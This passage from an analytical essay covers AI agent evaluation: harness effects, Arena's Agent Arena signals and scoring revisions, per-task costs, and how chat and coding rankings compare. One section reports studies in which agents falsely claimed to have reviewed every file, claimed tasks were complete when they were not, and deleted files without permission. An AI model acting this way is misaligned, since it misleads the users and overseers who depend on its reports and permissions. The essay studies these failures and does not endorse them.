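The choice of models matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, so almost any change to the harness would look large beside the differences between them. Chance alone would produce at least half of the variance between these three models, by a rough calculation from the variation Liu and Han found between repeated runs. The 7.8 figure therefore doesn't apply to a choice between a strong model and a weak one. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark Liu and Han cite, the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points, while the scores of one model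 in five harnesses spanned 4.9.

Liu and Han's own experiment shows that chance differences can easily be mistaken for a harness effect. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed 13% of results from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have counted as statistically significant if Liu and Han had done only that run.

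Small samples can also hide real effects. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between harnesses only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks would detect a five-point difference four times in five. HarnessTax repeated each task three times, which reduces the noise, but with only 30 tasks per benchmark it could still miss a five-point difference. The pass rates in the Scaffold Effect study each have a margin of error of about 14 points. So even where these studies report similar success, the harness could still have an effect large enough to change the order of closely matched models.

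Task difficulty explains some of the disagreement too. When Li and colleagues moved Claude Opus 5 from OpenHands to Pi, its score fell by 27 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but by only seven on a set of more general terminal tasks and three on a set of professional tasks. Long, difficult jobs give an agent more chances to get stuck or run out of time. Many of the bug fixes in HarnessTax were short enough for a simple harness to handle. But scores on hard tasks don't always differ much between harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

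Liu and Han did find large effects in some pairings of model and harness. OpenCode was eight to nine points behind the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, probably in part because it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply was cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. The evidence suggests that well-made harnesses with enough time usually differ by a few points in success, but a bad match between a model and a harness can lower success by much more. Harnesses differ more consistently in cost than in success.

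### The developer's own harness

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found no clear advantage to running a model in its developer's own harness. It compared developers' harnesses with an independent one, deepagents, on 80 private coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 passed 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The margins of error were several times larger than these differences.

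The near-tie for Claude came from two larger differences in opposite directions. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest tasks. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The time limit also affected the scores, since 22 of the 81 runs it cut off had already produced a patch that would pass.

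In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was the best harness for Claude Opus 5 on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any of them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.8 points higher in Pi than in Codex. It cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored eight points lower than in Pi.

Stronger models may depend less on their developers' harnesses. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) examines results from the software company Ramp, which ran models in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8 points in the generic harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4. But Muse Wonder, which Artificial Analysis rates about as highly as GPT-6.1 Terra, lost only 0.8. Claude Opus 5's poor results in Pi also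 show that even a strong model can do badly in a harness that doesn't suit it.

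## Agent Arena: scores from working sessions

SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench all use tasks prepared in advance. On 4 June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on whatever work visitors bring to the site's Agent Mode. In this mode, a model running in Arena's own harness can search the web, write files, run shell commands, generate images and ask the user questions.

### Why Agent Arena has no battles

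Arena (2026) said at the launch that agents' tasks were becoming both more varied and more complex, and that it wanted an evaluation that would grow with them. Votes between two answers are hard to extend to long jobs. One user spent 162 turns with an agent on the autopilot of a simulated underwater vehicle, and the agent made 494 tool calls while it repaired the physics and added new steering modes. To vote on this job, the user would have had to supervise two agents throughout. The agents' work would also have diverged, since each correction changes what an agent does next.

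In Agent Mode, each user works with a single agent, and Arena compares the results of sessions that used different models. Code Arena still uses votes, because its visitors can try two finished web applications side by side.

In one week around the launch, users gave Agent Mode 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code accounted for 17.5% of the tasks and debugging for 8.9%. Research, planning, and work with images or video each made up 10% to 11%. The agents made about two million tool calls, 45% of them shell commands, and wrote 40.3 million lines of code. About a quarter of sessions involved no tools, while 8% grew so long that the model received at least a million tokens of input in the final turn.

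### One session and its signals

Suppose a user asks for a chart that combines a year of sales spreadsheets. Arena picks a model at random and normally keeps it for the whole session. According to Arena's guide to Agent Mode (2026), the site doesn't reveal the model's name even after the user gives feedback, whereas it reveals the models' names at the end of a battle.

The agent writes a program, but it crashes because the agent misspelled a column name. The agent corrects the name and runs the program again. When the chart appears, the user writes, "Use euros, not dollars." The agent changes the currency, and the user replies, "Looks great," and clicks the approve button.

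Arena calls measurements taken from such a record "signals". The leaderboard began with five:

| Signal in June 2026 | How Arena scored it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on approve or disapprove for the task | Success |
| Praise versus complaint | A success if explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints | Success |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's response to a correction | Success |
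| Bash recovery | Shell commands needed to get past an error the model caused, with a penalty for giving up | One command |
| Tool hallucination | A failure if the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | No failure |

Bash is the program that runs the agent's shell commands. Three of the signals depend on the user's reactions, and the other two on what happened when the agent used its tools. A session can contain several tasks, so if the user in the example then asked for a slide presentation, Arena would record a separate result for it.

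### From outcomes to a score

Arena calculates a separate score for each signal and then averages them. If $Y$ is the outcome of a session on one signal, the score of model $m$ is

$$\tau_m = E[Y \mid m] - E[Y]$$

The first term is the average outcome with model $m$, and the second is the average over all the models, usually with equal weight for each. Statisticians call the difference a treatment effect, as in a medical trial where the treatment is a drug, and Arena called it "net improvement". A positive score means the model did better than the average model on the list.

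If Arena draws some models more often than others, or changes the odds from week to week, a plain average can mislead. Arena corrects for this with weights, as it does for uneven pairings in battles:

$$\hat\tau_m = \frac{\sum_{i:\,m_i=m} w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,m_i=m} w_i} - \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{q(m_i)}{p_i(m_i)}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model in session $i$, $p_i(m_i)$ is the probability that the session would get that model, and $q(m_i)$ is what that probability would be if Arena drew all models equally often.

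Imagine two models, A and B, and 100 sessions in each of two weeks. The tasks are easy in the first week, when Arena draws A only 20% of the time, and hard in the second, when it draws A 80% of the time:

| | Successes in week 1 | Successes in week 2 | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58% | 70% |
| Model B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72% | 60% |

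Model A is ten points better in both weeks, but the plain average puts it 14 points behind because it got most of the hard tasks. To correct this, each of A's sessions in week 1 gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each in week 2 gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Both weeks then count equally, and A's average is 70%. The two models average 65%, so A scores +5 and B scores −5.

If a third model joined and succeeded 80% of the time over the same two weeks, the average would rise to 70%, and A's score would fall to zero although A had not changed. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 at its high-effort setting fell from +10.7%, when it led the first leaderboard of 18 models, to +7.73% on the 49-model board of 13 August (Arena, 2026). The +10.7% also didn't mean that GPT-5.5 completed 10.7% more tasks than the average model, because the figure combined five kinds of outcome.

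### What random assignment does and doesn't establish

In ordinary use, people choose their models and may save the hardest jobs for the strongest one, so a strong model can have a worse record than a weak one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of real coding sessions, similarly warns that its comparisons between models are unreliable because each model had a different, non-random set of sessions. When models are assigned at random, each one gets a similar mix of users and jobs over enough sessions, so a difference in average outcomes is due to the model.

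Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the coding-only version of its leaderboard, covered 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models on 22 November. That is about 15,000 sessions per model, enough to measure a success rate to within one percentage point if every session produced a result.

Some sessions produce no result, however, and missing results can bring back the bias that random assignment removed. Suppose two models each satisfy 60 users out of 100, and all the satisfied users click approve. If the 40 disappointed users of the first model all click disapprove, its success rate is 60%. If 20 of the second model's 40 disappointed users close the page without clicking, and Arena counts only the clicks, its success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. More sessions would not remove the error, because it comes from how people react to each model.

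Arena may also break its rule of one model per session by switching to another model when a reply is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps the user but makes the session harder to score. Attributing the whole session to the original model would credit it with another model's work, and excluding the session would hide a failure.

A model that joins in October can't get any of September's tasks, and weighting can't correct for sessions it had no chance of getting. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if the tasks are changing quickly.

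Random assignment also can't show that a result would hold elsewhere. Arena varies only the main model, which decides which tools to call, and runs every model in the same harness. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra swapped ranks when Li and colleagues moved them between harnesses, so a model's lead in Agent Mode may not carry over to Claude Code or Codex. Arena plans to randomise other parts of the agent too, including the tools and the harness, which would let it estimate each part's average effect.

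The sessions reflect the interests of Arena's visitors as well. One of Arena's example coding prompts is for a browser game with screen shake and particle effects. Agent Mode can also handle work closer to a professional programmer's. A user can connect a GitHub repository, and the agent changes a copy of the code and opens a pull request. A company with an old payment system would learn more from the repository sessions than from the games, but the overall coding score combines them.

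### The autumn revisions

In autumn 2026 Arena found that two of its five signals had been giving too little credit to models that made few mistakes.

Until 30 September, steerability measured only what happened after a user corrected the agent. Suppose model A needs a correction on 10 tasks out of 100 and fixes 5 of them, while model B needs one on 40 and fixes 30. The old method would score A at 50% and B at 75%, even though users get 95 good results from A and 90 from B. The 10 tasks where A needs a correction may also be the hardest ones, where any model would struggle to recover.

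Random assignment gives both models similar tasks, but it didn't make their old scores comparable, because each score used a different set of tasks, those on which that model had gone wrong. Arena acknowledged that a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections but got no credit for it. The new method evaluates every agent turn that Arena can judge, so getting something right the first time now counts. Repeated corrections also weigh more heavily than one that the agent resolves immediately.

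The bash score had the same flaw. It was based on the number of commands a model needed to recover from an error, so it left out sessions without errors. It also treated any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the error. On 12 October Arena replaced the score with the number of failures per command and renamed the signal "bash reliability".

At the same time, Arena changed how it identifies a failure. Its old rules had flagged correct tests as errors, along with searches that found nothing, since a search command can return an error code when there are no matches. The rules also missed some errors in piped commands, which pass the output of one program to another. If the first program fails and the second works, the whole command can look successful. An AI judge now considers the purpose and result of each command, the cause of any error, and whether the agent fixed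 it within the same command.

An AI judge can recognise an empty search that a simple rule would misclassify, but it also makes mistakes and can favour some models' work over others'. A model can also improve its new score by running many easy commands, since two failures in 10 commands give a failure rate of 20%, but two in 40 give only 5%. Arena can measure bash reliability only in sessions where the agent used the shell, which were 41.1% of sessions in the launch week.

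Arena reported that many models shifted after the bash revision, but its changelog doesn't list their scores before and after. It promised to publish recalculated scores in its public datasets. The steerability revision was meant to benefit models that rarely need correction, so they should have gained from it. The leaderboards can't show how much each revision mattered, because between August and November Arena also added models, dropped a signal and changed the scale.

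The two faulty signals made up 40% of the headline score for almost four months, so the summer 2026 rankings warrant some caution. A model's rank could depend partly on how well it recovered from mistakes that a better model would not have made. Arena found the flaws itself and explained them publicly. The sessions behind both versions of steerability were equally well randomised, and only the definition of success changed.

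### The index since November

Since the update of 18 November, the main ranking has been called the Agent Arena Index and has used four signals:

| Signal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Task completion | How often users confirm that a task is done, based on their last approval or disapproval |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether a user gives more explicit praise than explicit complaints during a task |
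| Steerability | How well the agent follows the user's wishes over all the turns that Arena can judge |
| Bash reliability | How rarely the agent's shell commands fail through its own mistakes |

(Arena's guide still gives the older meanings of steerability and bash reliability in places, although the changelog describes the newer ones.)

Arena renamed "confirmed success" to "task completion" and dropped tool hallucination from the score. It had said in June that it would retire signals as they lost relevance. The four remaining signals have equal weight, so users' reactions now determine 75% of the score, up from 60%.

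Steerability rewards obedience more than good judgment. When users corrected agents in the June data, the agents sounded firm in 26% of cases, but refused to make the change in only 2.7% and argued that the user was wrong in 1.4%. A programmer might wrongly think a security check is unnecessary and tell an agent to remove it. An agent that removed it would probably score better than one that objected.

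The scale has changed too. Arena's guide of 18 November still describes the score as a net improvement, positive for models above the average and negative for those below. The Coding Index of 22 November uses points instead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487, and Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 1,380. Arena doesn't explain on the board how it converts net improvement into points.

Users in these sessions never chose between the two models, so the 107-point lead shouldn't be read as a win rate. In Text Arena, where ratings look similar, the same lead would mean winning about 65% of votes. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 had 1,338 points and Opus 5.5 had 1,334, so the lead doesn't show a large advantage in finished work. Nearly all of it must come from the other three signals.

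### Cost per task

A model's price per token is a poor guide to what a job will cost. Arena noticed at the launch that some models with low prices were expensive in practice, because they took more steps or users needed more turns. In August it began publishing the cost per task, measured in real sessions.

To do this, Arena first has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. In Arena's example, a user wants a piece of music rearranged for the violin. The user and the agent discuss the details for four turns, the agent produces the final version, and the user moves on. Arena counts the four turns as one task.

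Later tasks in a session cost more because the model reprocesses the earlier conversation at every turn. Users tend to stay longer with models they like, so a simple average would make popular models look expensive. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks of each session. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the later part of long projects, so someone who keeps an agent working in one session all day will probably pay more per task than the published figure.

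The leaderboard normally shows each model's median cost per task. On 13 August, Claude Opus 5 cost $1.78 per task at its high-effort setting and $3.31 at its maximum setting, but the two settings had almost identical net improvement scores, +12.19% and +11.95%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored +4.28% at $0.04 per task. Arena also marks the models on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model scores higher for the same price or less.

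The range had widened by 22 November. On the Coding Index, the median task cost $33.11 and took an hour with Claude Fable 5.2, and cost $8.60 and took 26 minutes with Claude Opus 5.5, both at their maximum settings. With models at the cheap end of the frontier, it cost one or two cents. Tasks vary so much that the median can be misleading for a particular user. Arena's example of a median task is a simple website front end that takes several minutes, while a long task might be a mobile app that the user works on for hours. Arena also publishes the 95th percentile, which is a better guide for long tasks.

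### When users approve work they haven't checked

Three of the four signals depend on what users notice. In the launch data, users handed over a complete piece of work in 45% of opening messages and left the agent to work on its own in another 14%, while they gave step-by-step directions in only 1%. After the first reply, half of the users took back some control, but a user can ask for many changes to a website without reading its code. Even when the agent works in a connected repository and Arena displays every changed line, the score doesn't show whether the user looked at the changes.

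This matters because agents often describe their work inaccurately. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open all the files. In about four-fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So roughly half of all runs ended with a misleading report. Those runs missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

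A user who received such a report in Agent Mode would have good reason to click approve. If the user thanked the agent for a thorough review, that would count as praise. If the user corrected nothing and no command failed, the other two signals would show nothing wrong. The agent could score higher than one that admitted it had skipped some files.

False reports seem to be less common in ordinary sessions. When users asked for several things at once, Arena found that agents covered every part in 58% of cases, left a part incomplete in 34% and dropped one without saying so in 8%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. The three sources measure different things. Smyth and colleagues chose a job in which skipping files is easy to do and hard to notice, and the 1.8% covers only severe cases.

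Arena now tracks such behaviour on a separate leaderboard, the Alignment Index, which it launched on 8 October 2026. It measures three kinds of failure:

- Unauthorised action: the agent does something that the user did not ask for or permit.
- False attribution: the agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.
- Deceptive completion: the agent says that a task is complete when it isn't.

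Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations of models generally did better than older ones. But even frontier models deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never made. The Alignment Index is separate from the Agent Arena Index and the Coding Index, so falsely reporting a successful test may not lower an agent's scores on those two unless the user finds out.

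## Chat and coding rankings compared, November 2026

Arena updated both the Text Arena and the Coding Index on 22 November 2026, so readers can compare a model's chat and agentic coding results from the same day. The effort setting has to match too, because it can change a result a lot. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked third on the Coding Index at its maximum setting and twelfth at its high setting.

### Models on both boards

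These eight models were on both boards with the same setting:

| Model | Text Arena rank | Text Arena rating | Coding Index rank | Coding Index points | Rank on task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 1527 | 7 | 1,291 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | 1520 | 16 or lower | – | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 1512 | 4 | 1,327 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 1507 | 5 | 1,315 | 8 |
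| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1502 | 1 | 1,487 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 1502 | 10 | 1,263 | 11 |
| Beam 1.0 | 117 | – | 58 | – | 16 or lower |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 149 | – | 65 | – | 16 or lower |

The chat and coding rankings have little in common near the top. Gemini 4 Carbon leads in chat but is seventh in coding, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads in coding but is eighth in chat. Among the first six models in the table, the rank correlation is −0.26, so models that ranked higher in chat tended to rank slightly lower in coding.

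Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship. The correlation's margin of error runs from about −0.9 to 0.7, and leaving out Gemini 4 Argon changes the correlation to 0.10. Adding Beam and Nemotron to the original six raises it to 0.48, because both are far behind the others on both boards.

GPT-6.2 Astra, sixth on the Coding Index, isn't in the table. If it was on the Text Arena by 22 November, it ranked 16th or lower. Arena's changelog lists GPT-6 Astra as joining the Text Arena on 11 September, but has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra up to 26 October.

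GPT-6 Astra was eighth on the Coding Index and probably 42nd on Arena's mid-November chat board. The prices and vote counts on that board also suggest that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was 14th in chat, though it was 63rd of 69 on the Coding Index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 24th on both. With these three included, the correlation across eleven models is about 0.6.

The companies at the top differ as well. Anthropic (six), OpenAI (six) and Google (three) took the first fifteen places on the Coding Index. Anthropic (eight), Google (four) and Meta (three) took the first fifteen on the Text Arena, where OpenAI's best entry was 23rd in mid-November.

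### Scales, margins and finished tasks

The chat and coding scores are on different scales. Gemini 4 Carbon's 25-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 in chat means it should win about 54% of votes between them, but Fable 5.2's 196-point lead over Carbon in coding can't be read as a win rate.

Ranks are hard to compare too, because the Text Arena has 427 entries, going back to early 2023, while the Coding Index has 69, nearly all from 2026. Beam 1.0 is in the top 30% of the Text Arena and the bottom 20% of the Coding Index, but much of that difference comes from the old models ranked below it in the Text Arena.

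The chat ratings are also so close that their margins of error overlap. In mid-November the rank spread was 3 to 10 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 to 14 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 was newer and probably had a wider margin. With a margin of ±10 points, typical for a model with about 4,000 votes, it could have ranked anywhere from third to about 20th. Even then, chance would not easily explain Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2. Arena's summary of the Coding Index gives no margins.

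Fable 5.2 leads the Coding Index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its maximum setting was first on task completion, with 1,346 points to Fable 5.2's 1,338. If the index is a plain average of its four signals, Fable 5.2 was ahead of Sonnet 5.5 by an average of about 210 points on the other three (praise, steerability and bash reliability). Those qualities may matter a lot to someone who works alongside an agent all day. A user who only wants the task done would get about the same result from Sonnet 5.5, at a median cost of $8.38 per task instead of $33.11.

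Among the six leading models, using task completion instead of the full index leaves the correlation with chat close to zero, at −0.09.

### Chat, code and office work in Agent Arena

The Text Arena and the Coding Index differ in almost everything: the tasks, the software around the model and the way Arena computes the score. A comparison that Arena published in August 2026 changes only the tasks. It split more than 1.7 million Agent Mode sessions into three categories and ranked the models separately in each, with the same signals and the same harness:

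- Code: writing and debugging code, automating workflows and analysing data.
- Chat: creative writing, learning, personal questions, everyday research, and making images or other media.
- Work: documents, professional research, planning and professional writing.

The Work category included 69.1% of tasks, Chat 39.0% and Code 38.8%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a task can belong to several categories.

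GPT-5.6 Sol was first in Code, Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting was first in Chat, and Opus 5 at its high setting was first in Work and overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall but third in Chat, ahead of every newer model except the two versions of Opus 5. The differences were larger further down the list, where DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked more than twenty places lower in Chat than in Code.

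The order of the models can change with the task even when the method stays the same. The overlap between categories probably hides some of the effect, since a session that counts as both Chat and Code pulls the two rankings together. However, Arena gave no margins for these ranks, and two of the signals it used in August had flaws that it corrected in the autumn. A drop of twenty places in the middle of a crowded list could also reflect a small difference in score.

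The Chat category is still agent work, so GPT-5.6 Luna's low place there doesn't explain its place in the Text Arena.

### Rankings from outside Arena

Other organisations have also found that the best model overall need not be the best at coding. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the scores down by subject:

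| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Much of GPT-6 Astra's overall lead comes from mathematics, where it set a record of 170. But the differences between the two models are small. Epoch AI gave a range of 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model with an overall score of 161. Some of that uncertainty affects all models in the same way and would cancel out in a comparison, but a gap of two or three points could still be due to chance.

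Results were similar for the next version of Astra on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most impact, and a different choice could have changed the overall winner.

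Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its employees judge the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the next round of Epoch's tasks, however, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. In research, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

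If the tasks and the marking were the same in both rounds, Anthropic's newer model gained 17 points in a month and OpenAI's gained none. But the tasks come from one small organisation, and people marked the results by hand, so another employer might find a smaller gap or a different winner. Few of the tasks resemble fixing a bug. The result is evidence that models with equal benchmark scores can perform differently at work, but it is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better programmer.

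An older pair of models shows that a chat rating can stay out of line with other results for a long time. In November 2026, the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranked 101st on the Text Arena, while Claude Sonnet 4, released two months after it, ranked 186th. Their ratings differed by about 52 points, so ChatGPT-4o should win 57% of votes between them. ChatGPT-4o also ranked higher when Arena counted only votes on software prompts, but the two were closer, at 128th and 182nd.

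The closest available relatives of these two models rank in the opposite order on Epoch AI's index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Sonnet 4 replaced, scored 141.8 in 2025, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.3. Their ranges don't overlap. The March version of ChatGPT-4o may have been a good deal stronger than the November one, but it would have needed to gain 12.5 points to match even Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

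### Agreement over the whole range of models

These examples all involve models that are close together or were picked because their results differ. Over a wide range of models, chat votes and benchmarks agree well. Epoch AI's index and the Text Arena share 33 models with roughly matching settings, from GPT-4.1 to Claude Fable 5, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.80.

It is therefore possible to make a fair guess at a model's benchmark results from its chat rating alone. Larger and newer models tend to be better at most tasks, including explaining a recipe and repairing a program. A single score such as Epoch's index depends on this pattern and would mean little if every benchmark ranked the models differently.

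The agreement gets weaker when the comparison covers a narrower range. Dividing the 33 models into three groups by their score on Epoch's index gives these results:

| Models | Scores on Epoch's index | Width of range | Rank correlation with the Text Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 | 137.5–161.0 | 23.5 | 0.80 |
| Top 11 | 149.6–161.0 | 11.4 | 0.70 |
| Bottom 11 | 137.5–144.2 | 6.7 | 0.46 |
| Middle 11 | 144.3–147.1 | 2.8 | 0.11 |

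The correlation falls as the range of scores narrows. It is lowest in the middle group, so a low correlation is not unique to the strongest models. The chat and coding rankings order the strongest models differently in November because their scores are close together. Lee's three highest overall scores, for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were only four points apart.

A simple model of two tests explains the pattern. Suppose a model's score on one test is $g + u$ and its score on the other is $g + v$. Here $g$ is general ability, which counts in both tests, while $u$ and $v$ stand for everything that counts in only one of them, including luck. If $u$ and $v$ are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the tests is

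$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Across models from several years, general ability might vary three times as much as the specific part, which gives a correlation of 9/10, or 0.90. Among the leaders it might vary only half as much as the specific part, and the correlation is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. The tests are the same in both cases. Only the choice of models has changed.

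Factor analysis extends this idea to many tests by looking for a few hidden abilities that could explain all the correlations between test scores. A strong first factor corresponds to $g$, and a second factor appears if some models do better than $g$ predicts on one group of tests and worse on another.

The rankings of the 33 models hint at a second factor. All nine OpenAI models in the group that reason before answering, from o3-mini to GPT-5.2, rank lower in chat than on Epoch's index. Among the 33, GPT-5.2 is fifth on the index and 15th in chat. GPT-4.1, the only other OpenAI model in the group, does not reason before answering and ranks ten places higher in chat than on the index. Of the eight Claude models, five rank higher in chat and two rank lower. OpenAI's models are related, so they don't amount to nine independent pieces of evidence, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why all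 nine rank lower in chat.

### Different tasks

The most obvious explanation is that chat users and programmers ask for different things. Arena's August categories support this explanation because they changed little besides the tasks.

The subject of the prompt can't fully explain why the chat and coding rankings differ. If it did, the Text Arena's software category should resemble the Coding Index more closely than the full chat ranking does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fits that pattern, rising from about 42nd in chat to 15th on software prompts. But Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in coding, falls from eighth to outside the top fifteen, and Gemini 4 Carbon is first on software prompts, as it is in the full chat ranking.

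The chat and coding rankings may differ more because of how much work the tasks take than because of their subject. With Fable 5.2, the median chat task on the Text Arena cost $0.24, while the median task on the Coding Index cost $33.11 and took an hour. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the costs were $0.05 and $2.17. A model has little chance to benefit from planning or checking its work when the answer is short.

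In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026), an experienced user, judged Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. The ratings fit this account, with the two models five points apart in chat and 107 points apart in coding at their maximum settings. Their near-tie on task completion fits it less well.

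### Answers that voters cannot check

Voters may also be unable to tell which answer is better, since in the software category they usually read code without running it. If so, votes should match the coding results more closely when people can try the program.

Arena's WebDev rankings give some support to the idea that rankings depend on what voters can check. WebDev voters use the finished applications, and in June 2026 they ranked Claude Fable 5 first by a wide margin. On the Text Arena in November, the same model was in a group of Claude models separated by only a few points. But WebDev also involves longer tasks and agents that use tools, so the two boards differ in the work as well as in what voters can check. A cleaner experiment would show the same pairs of answers to two groups of voters and let only one group run the code.

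This explanation works better for wide gaps that look narrow in chat than for reversals. If voters couldn't tell two models apart, they would choose each about half the time. They chose Gemini 4 Carbon over Fable 5.2 somewhat more often than that, even after Arena's correction for length and formatting, so they must have preferred something in its answers.

### What developers train for

Developers may put more effort into some skills than others. The differences between companies are what one would expect if OpenAI had concentrated on mathematics and long tasks, and Meta on conversation. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranks about 14th in chat and 63rd in coding, a gap that would be hard to explain by chance.

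Companies seldom publish what they train for, so the main evidence for their priorities is the results that those priorities are supposed to explain. If voters dislike how OpenAI's reasoning models write, the same pattern would appear whatever OpenAI intended. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick remains the clearest case because Meta said it had optimised it for conversation.

Training can distort benchmark results as well as votes. Hong and colleagues mention that developers sometimes train AI specifically to do well on a benchmark, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. A model could therefore do well on coding tests and still disappoint programmers. Agent Arena is less exposed to this because visitors bring their own tasks, but a developer could still train a model to win users' approval.

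### Errors that accumulate

A small difference in reliability per step can become a large difference in success on a long task. Suppose model A gets each step right 99% of the time and model B 98%, and neither repairs its mistakes. If mistakes are independent and one is enough to fail the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $0.99^n$ for A and $0.98^n$ for B.

The last column of this table converts the difference into Arena's scale. It assumes that voters always choose a correct result over a wrong one, and choose at random if both are right or both are wrong:

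| Steps | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 3 points |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 30 points |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 83 points |

The Text Arena would need a very large number of votes to detect the three-point difference on single answers, but after 100 steps, A succeeds almost three times as often as B. This could explain why models that perform almost equally well in chat perform very differently on long coding tasks.

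However, real agents can repair mistakes. Programming tools report many errors immediately, and the agent can try again. If both models noticed and fixed 90% of their mistakes, A would finish 100 steps 90% of the time and B 82% of the time, so most of the gap would disappear.

Accumulated errors alone also can't reverse a ranking. If one model is more reliable than another at every step, it will be ahead after one step and after a hundred. For Gemini 4 Carbon to lead in chat and Claude Fable 5.2 in coding, the models would have to differ in another skill that matters mainly in long tasks.

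That skill could be repairing mistakes. If A fixed half of its mistakes and B fixed 90%, A would finish 100 steps 61% of the time and B 82%. B would then do much better on long tasks despite making twice as many mistakes, but slightly worse on single answers, where it can't fix anything. It is unknown whether Fable 5.2 repairs mistakes better than Carbon, and Arena's bash signal no longer measures recovery.

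## How to measure chat, coding and tool use separately

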